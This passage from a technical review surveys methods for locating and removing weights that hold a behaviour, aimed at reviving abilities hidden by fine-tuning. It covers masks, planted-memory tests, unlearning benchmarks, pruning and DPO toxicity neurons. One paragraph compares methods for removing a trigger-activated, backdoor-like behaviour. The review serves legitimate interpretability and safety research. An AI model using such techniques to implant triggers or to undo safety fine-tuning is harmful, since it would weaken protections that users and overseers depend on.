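In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair happens without backups switching on. Suppose one component adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later component always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first component then lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the later component no longer subtracts 0.7.

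To test whether later units switch on only after a failure, researchers varied the strength of an internal signal in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. Such a unit's response would have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 later units, 68 instead responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it.

A scan can detect a counterweight, which has an effect in the intact model, but not a dormant backup, which has none. GPT-2 small seems to contain both. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally lower the model's preference for the right name account for 39% of the self-repair after the same three heads are removed. Other heads had no large negative effect beforehand and began to help only after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this model followed their rule,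 which leaves some room for another mechanism.

**Model size.** In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the same kind of sentence. They removed enough heads from each model to eliminate a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million weights made up for all of it, while the one with 12 billion still lost 0.38. Self-repair may therefore be less of an obstacle in larger models, although McGrath and colleagues measured 70% self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights, which suggests that the task matters too. None of these researchers looked for backups to a wrapper added by fine-tuning, so it is unknown how often such backups exist.

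### Learning which weights to remove

A learned mask makes a keep-or-remove choice for every candidate and adjusts all the choices together, so it can take interactions into account without listing pairs. An early example is the work of Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, who used masks to remove unwanted behaviours. Adapted to revival, their procedure is:

1. Multiply each weight *w*ᵢ by a mask value *m*ᵢ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Start with every mask value at 1.
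2. Compute the loss on the earlier task and add a penalty, *λ* × ∑(1 − *m*ᵢ), which grows with the amount removed.
3. Use the gradient of this total to adjust the mask values, leaving the weights themselves unchanged.
4. Repeat with a gradually larger *λ*, so that the search first finds removals that work and then drops the unnecessary ones.
5. Round each mask value to 0 or 1, using a threshold such as 0.5, and test the resulting model.

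Gradient descent needs small steps, and a strict choice between keeping and removing weights doesn't allow them, so the method uses values between 0 and 1. At 0.3 seconds per gradient, 1,000 steps would take about five minutes in the small transformer.

To make GPT-2 small's output less toxic, Li and colleagues used masking to choose which of the 11,611 connections between its main components to cut. Cutting 12 connections lowered the average toxicity score from about 0.45 to 0.33 and raised the loss on ordinary text only from 4.26 to 4.28. They also masked individual weights in a digit classifier with about 38,000 weights, using only 30 images of the digit they wanted it to stop recognising. Removing 400 weights lowered accuracy on new images of that digit from nearly 100% to 21%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%.

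Rounding the mask can undo its training. In the example with ten weights of 1 and a constant of −9, the gradient lowers all ten mask values equally, and the error reaches zero when each value is 0.9. Rounding then returns them all to 1, and the error comes back. The penalty in step 2 doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for removing a tenth of each of ten weights as for removing one whole weight. In the digit experiment, Li and colleagues instead used the square root of the amount removed from each weight. That penalty is about 3.2 for the ten partial removals and 1 for the single complete one, so it favours removing whole weights.

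Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, avoid the final rounding step. They give each weight an adjustable score and always run the model with a binary mask that keeps only the highest-scoring weights. Since this selection has no useful gradient, they use an approximation called a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the model had multiplied each weight by its score.

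A learned mask can still miss redundant weights. A mask value of 1 acts like the gates described earlier, so its gradient is the gradient-times-weight score. This score is zero for *v*₁ and *v*₂, so neither mask value changes. But if both mask values start at 0.4, their sum is 0.8, the gradient is not zero, and both fall towards zero. Repeating the search from several random starting masks therefore improves the chance of finding such weights, although starting values that are too low may damage the earlier task.

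### A mask can create a behaviour

A successful mask is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing weights can teach a model something new. The clearest example is Bit-Mask Tuning, described in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (ICML 2026). It learns whether to keep or zero each weight in one matrix of each transformer block and changes nothing else. In the largest models tested, zeroing fewer than 0.05% of the weights matched the accuracy of fine-tuning all of them. This held for learning from examples, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. With reinforcement learning, the accuracy gap narrowed steadily as the models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

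The idea is older than language models of this size. *Piggyback* (2018) used masks to adapt one fixed network to several tasks, and *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did the same with language models. Yu and colleagues also cite several studies in which pruning alone made networks with random weights more accurate. A random network has no earlier ability for its weights to suppress, so in those cases choosing which weights to keep must have created the ability.

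Suppose a network has only ever counted the letters in strings of a's and b's. Its output is *p* × (number of a's) + *q* × (number of b's), with both weights equal to 1. Removing *q* makes it count only the a's, and it does so perfectly. The network had never done that task before, but a researcher who saw only the result might conclude that *q* had been suppressing an ability to count a's.

In a revival experiment, the model could do the earlier task before fine-tuning, so it is plausible that the ability is still there but hidden. But if fine-tuning erased the ability, a mask trained on examples of the earlier task might rebuild it, much as retraining would. Success on new examples doesn't rule this out, because a rebuilt ability can generalise too. Good performance on other tasks doesn't rule it out either, since Bit-Mask Tuning added new skills while preserving accuracy on earlier ones.

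Masks can also improve fine-tuned models, and the results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Zhang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B for programming, then learned a mask that removed 10% of the weights in four of its layers. The mask raised the model's score on a programming test from 29.4 to 31.8, while a random mask lowered it to 28.0. The removed weights may have been harmful, or learning the mask may have acted as further training.

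The number of possible masks gives a rough idea of how much of a revived ability the mask itself could have created. Choosing 15 of the small transformer's 10,400 rows takes about 160 bits of information. Choosing which 0.05% of the weights to zero in a model with 8 billion takes tens of millions of bits, enough to encode a great deal about the training examples. A revival from removing one weight or a few neurons is therefore much harder to explain as a new ability than a revival from a mask that removes millions of weights. A researcher could measure this risk directly by learning a mask of the same size in a similar model that was never trained on the earlier task. If that model does just as well, the original mask is not evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning.

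## Checking that the weights found are the right ones

When removing weights revives the earlier task, those weights had some effect, but removing them may only have offset the wrapper, or the search may have created the ability instead of uncovering it. The most direct way to judge a search method is to try it on a model whose builder chose in advance which weights would hold the behaviour.

### Planting a text in chosen weights

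Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made such models from four language models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data was older than that, so none of them knew the sentences. For each sentence, the procedure was:

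1. Choose 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random. A neuron here is a single unit inside an MLP block.
2. Train only the outgoing weights of those neurons on the sentence, until the model can recite it almost perfectly.
3. Use each search method to rank the neurons in every layer.
4. Measure recall, the share of the chosen neurons that the method ranks near the top.

The comparison covered five methods. One was an exhaustive scan for the neurons whose removal most raised the loss on the sentence. Another was integrated gradients, computed as each neuron's output moved from zero to its actual value. "Activations" multiplied the size of a neuron's output by the size of its outgoing weights, without using a gradient. Slimming and Hard Concrete both learned masks. Hard Concrete pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, so rounding changes them less.

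The table gives recall in percent when the text was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method selected 0.1% of the neurons in each layer. The last column gives the time to score every neuron for one text in the largest model.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 1 minute |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 12 seconds |
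| Exhaustive scan | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 | 43 minutes |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 | 0.3 seconds |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

Every method did far better than guessing, but even the best missed about half of the neurons it was meant to find. Hard Concrete's recall rose to between 68% and 94% when it selected 0.5% of all neurons instead of 0.1%.

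The scan took about 12 times as long as integrated gradients and found almost the same share of the neurons. If errors in the gradient estimates had been the main problem, the scan should have done much better, because it measures each neuron's effect exactly. Chang and colleagues suggest that the learned masks did best because they choose neurons jointly, while the other methods score each one separately. The result is weaker evidence about the gradient-times-weight score, which uses a single gradient and probably has larger errors than integrated gradients.

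Some of the missed neurons may not be mistakes, because the model may not need every neuron trained on a sentence to recite it. Unneeded neurons are less likely when the text is concentrated in fewer neurons, and recall was indeed higher with 0.1% of the neurons than with 1%, even though a random guess was a tenth as likely to be right. Choosing a different random set of neurons in the smallest model changed recall by at most 1.5 percentage points.

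Only the planted weights changed in this test, so anyone with a copy of the original model could find them all by subtracting its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. The recall figures therefore apply to a researcher who has only the fine-tuned model.

A stored sentence also differs from a wrapper, which alters the output of an existing ability. Jain and colleagues compiled models with a known counting mechanism, but fine-tuning could put the wrapper anywhere in the model. To plant a wrapper in a known place, a researcher could take a model that counts a's and fine-tune only a few randomly chosen neurons on strings with exactly one more b than a. The search should then find those neurons, and restoring their original weights should make the model count a's again.

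### Removing a text the model already knew

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as famous quotations, poems, software licences and lists. They collected 505 texts for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Nobody knows which neurons store these texts, so they removed the top-ranked neurons for one text and measured accuracy on that text and on the others.

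The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest were removed.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target text | GPT-2 XL, other texts | Pythia 6.9B, target text | Pythia 6.9B, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Exhaustive scan | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
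| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods ranked in roughly the same order as in the planted test, which is reassuring because the two tests measure success differently. The scan has no result for Pythia 6.9B because 500 texts at 8.5 hours each would have taken about 177 days.

It is fairer to compare Hard Concrete and integrated gradients at similar levels of erasure, because Hard Concrete seems less specific but also erased more of the target. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score on the target by 29.2 points and on the other texts by 3.8. Integrated gradients needed five times as many neurons for a similar result, with drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points. In Pythia 2.8B, however, integrated gradients did less harm to the other texts at the same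 level of erasure, lowering their score by 2.1 points compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

The harm often fell on related texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address made the model worse at other addresses, and the methods could not separate the neurons for the order of the planets from those for the order of the zodiac signs. The deletion test cannot show whether the methods were imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the neurons are shared, no method could remove one text without harming the others.

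### Comparing methods by accuracy and running time

Maini, Mozer and colleagues studied memorisation in image networks in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave 10% of the training pictures a wrong label, which a network can reproduce only by memorising it. For each picture, they removed the most important neurons one after another until the network changed its answer. Mislabelled pictures often took only about five removals. On average, they took about a third as many as correctly labelled ones.

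The correctly labelled pictures are an essential control. If removing five neurons changed the answer for any picture, doing so for a memorised picture would be weak evidence that those five store its answer. Even with this control, memorised answers may be easier to disrupt, so that almost any damage to the network changes them. Removing random neurons until each answer changes would test this.

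Maini and colleagues found stronger evidence by controlling where memorisation happened. They reserved some neurons for individual pictures and activated them in training only when the network saw those pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, removing the reserved neurons after training cut the network's accuracy in reproducing the wrong labels from 99% to 3%, with only a minor effect on correctly labelled pictures. This shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

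They also checked claims about layers by resetting one layer to its starting values and retraining it on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised. Those labels must have survived in the rest of the network.

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 methods for preventing or removing memorisation. The table shows some of the methods that remove neurons or weights after training. The small model continues number sequences that follow a rule, and it had memorised some sequences with random errors. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

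| Method | Small model: still memorised | Accuracy | Seconds | Pythia 6.9B: still memorised | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.7% | 97.0% | – | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Neuron scan | 29.3% | 92.9% | 33 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6% | 87.7% | 5,552 | – | – | – |
| Activations | 0% | 87.4% | 0.3 | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1% | 94.7% | 0.2 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 |
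| Largest gradients | 0.8% | 94.3% | 0.4 | 6.1% | 33.1 | 10 |
| Greedy gradient search | 6.0% | 95.9% | 17 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 36,314 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% | 96.1% | 6 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 233 |

The last three methods remove individual weights. "Largest gradients" removes the weights with the largest absolute gradients in each layer. The greedy search, a version of the one by Maini and colleagues, took about ten hours on Pythia 6.9B. BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced, learns a mask over weights and adds a penalty for harming unrelated text. That penalty largely explains why it balances removing memorised text with preserving performance on other text so well. Without it, the same kind of mask left 3.2% of the memorised text in Pythia 6.9B but raised perplexity to 29.4. A revival search could use a similar penalty for damage to other tasks.

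The neuron scan's results depended on the task. It did badly on number sequences, but in a small language model that had memorised text with random errors, it removed all the memorised sequences and raised perplexity only from 56.9 to 57.3. When the same kind of model had instead learned to repeat one word after a trigger, the scan removed none of that behaviour, and most of the other methods also failed. BalancedSubnet removed the behaviour completely but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9.

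The ranking also conflicts with the one from Chang and colleagues. Activations was their weakest method overall, yet here it removed more memorised text from Pythia 6.9B than Hard Concrete did, with less damage. This may be because Chang and colleagues looked for separate neurons for each text, whereas this comparison measured how well a method removed many texts. A method may be good at only one of these tasks, so neither ranking reliably predicts which method will find a wrapper.

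### Changing the behaviour without finding its weights

Successfully removing information from a model doesn't prove that a method found where the model stored it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting information in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took 1,200 invented people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses and birth cities, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the available weights. Training on data about a group updated only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text updated the whole model.

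This design makes simple subtraction much less useful, because every weight can change. The planted weights were also hard to recognise from their values. A classifier trained to identify them scored 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing.

The researchers then used existing methods to make the model forget three of the groups, and checked whether the methods had changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a random planted weight receives a higher score for change than a random other weight, which is 0.5 for guessing. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the true locations scored 0.915. Yet the existing method had made the model forget the addresses almost as well.

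When Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses returned if the forgetting method had been given their locations in the weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method was equally resistant to this retraining. Locating information precisely can therefore make its removal more lasting, but it isn't always necessary.

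None of the methods in this test was a revival search, and the one that scored 0.515 adjusts the model until the answers disappear and doesn't try to locate anything. The result therefore doesn't show that gradient-times-weight scores would fail. It shows that a change in output is weak evidence that a method has found the right weights, especially when the method can adjust many weights by any amount. Setting a few weights to zero allows much less freedom, which is why Chang and colleagues preferred removal to gradient-based editing as a test.

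Boglioni and colleagues also explain why agreement between two search methods is not enough to show that they found the right weights. If a researcher treats one method's choices as the right answer, a second method scores well by making the same mistakes. Planting the behaviour avoids this because the researcher fixes its location before any search begins.

### Controls for a revival experiment

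Most researchers have only one fine-tuned model and no planted answer to check against, so they need controls. The simplest control is to remove random sets of weights of the same size. In the deletion test, removing random sets caused a loss of at most half a percentage point, so the losses of up to 58 points from removing the selected weights were not a general effect of removing that many weights.

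A random set can be too weak a comparison, though, because most weights in the compiled counting models started at or near zero, and removing one at random would usually change almost nothing. A fairer control replaces each selected weight with a random one of similar size from the same matrix. For neurons, the replacement should come from the same layer and have a row of weights of similar overall magnitude.

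Testing 999 matched sets on the small transformer would take under two minutes. If the selected set beats all of them on held-out examples, a typical set would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same. That would show the result is unusual, but finding out whether another set does as well or better requires a search.

A more demanding control repeats the whole search on a model that should have no such weights. Jain and colleagues had a version of this control in the compiled models they fine-tuned without the planted correlation, where removing single weights did not produce the large gain. A revival experiment also needs their check that the model isn't giving the same answer to every input.

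Tests on other tasks should include tasks similar to the fine-tuned one. When Chang and colleagues removed 0.5% of GPT-2 XL's neurons with Hard Concrete, perplexity on random text changed by only 0.11, from about 10.2, but accuracy on other memorised texts fell by 4.8 points. A general measure can miss this kind of harm, so tests of a counting model should include counting c's, counting pairs of letters and finding the position of a letter.

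New inputs should also include cases that don't fit patterns shared by all the search examples. If every search string contained between five and ten a's, a set of weights could pass a held-out test with similar strings and still fail on strings with two or twenty. Repeating the search with different random starting values, and repeating the fine-tuning, shows whether the result depends on one lucky run.

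### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

Evidence from 2026 on weight-sparse transformers, the kind that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, shows why new inputs and repeated searches matter. Only a small fraction of the weights in these models are nonzero, and pruning the models for a particular task leaves small circuits that look easy to interpret.

In one task, the model read a sentence naming two people and had to continue it with "him" or "her" to match the first person. During pruning, every sentence named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The complete model was right about 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But when researchers pruned it 100 times from different random starts, many of the 77 successful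 runs produced circuits that almost always failed on such sentences. These circuits had done well during pruning by following a rule that the model did not follow.

Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to say "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten units at a similar loss, so the size of a circuit is still some evidence of whether the model learned the task. A revival search could include the same control by looking for removals that make the model report, say, three fewer than the number of a's. If that takes as few removals as reviving the true count, the revival is not evidence of a surviving ability.

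Units can change roles when the rest of the network is missing. One unit responded to men's names in the complete model and to women's names in the pruned one. A possible remedy is to remove many random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts instead of always removing all of them. A circuit the model really uses should keep working whichever subset is missing.

These results cast doubt on the pruning method but don't rule out small circuits. A revival experiment is also less exposed to the problem, because removing 15 neurons leaves almost the whole model running as before, while pruning for a circuit removes nearly everything.

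### Components that move during fine-tuning

A correct list of the components that matter for a task can become outdated. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the common practice of finding these components and then fine-tuning only those. They treated individual matrices as components, such as the key matrix of one attention head, and tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning two language models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights.

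The circuits changed substantially, even for examples that the model already answered perfectly. Components in the attention heads changed more than those in the MLP blocks, with a measured shift about twice as large on a task of continuing repeated patterns.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on arithmetic in three ways. They trained all the components, only the 800 that a circuit search had selected, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training the selected components worked better than training everything, but no better than training the random ones. Without the random control, the improvement would have looked like evidence that localisation had worked, when it may have come from training fewer weights.

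Localisation did help when the circuit was up to date. The researchers fine-tuned the model normally, found the circuit in the finished version, and used it to choose which components to train in a new run from the original model. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic. They also argue that older circuits remain useful for factual knowledge, which depends more on the stable MLP blocks, but the evidence for this is modest. In a test of forgetting facts about biology, the selected components scored 0.736 and the random ones 0.716, while for repeated patterns the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

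Circuits chosen with gradient estimates moved less than those chosen with learned masks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that gradients partly predict how training will change a model. But final accuracy on arithmetic was almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.74, so the smaller movement had little practical benefit there.

A revival search mostly avoids this problem because it finds and removes weights in the same finished model. The problem returns if a researcher uses a map of the pretrained model to decide where to look in the fine-tuned one, or assumes that a wrapper stays in the same place from one checkpoint to the next.

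### How much of the effect a few neurons explain

The neurons a search finds can be relevant and still explain only a small part of what fine-tuning did. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activity of a few neurons that promote toxic words. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this claim by setting the activity of 256 neurons in the original model to their average levels after DPO. They chose the neurons whose outgoing weights best matched a toxic direction inside the model.

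| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes in activity throughout the MLP blocks. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted in the direction that reduced toxicity, and the others shifted the opposite way. Changing only the helpful half in the original model reduced toxicity by about as much as DPO did, and by more in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B. This is partly expected, because Yang and colleagues selected these neurons by how they changed during DPO and left out the ones that shifted the opposite way.

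The original explanation was incomplete but not baseless, since 256 of GPT-2 Medium's roughly 100,000 MLP neurons accounted for far more than their proportional share of the effect. Andrew Lee, the first author of the 2024 paper, also co-wrote the later one, which presents the toxic neurons as part of the explanation. Another small set might account for more of the effect, because the test selected neurons by the direction of their outgoing weights and did not search for the set with the largest measured effect. A learned mask limited to 256 neurons would be a fairer test of whether so few can reproduce most of the change.
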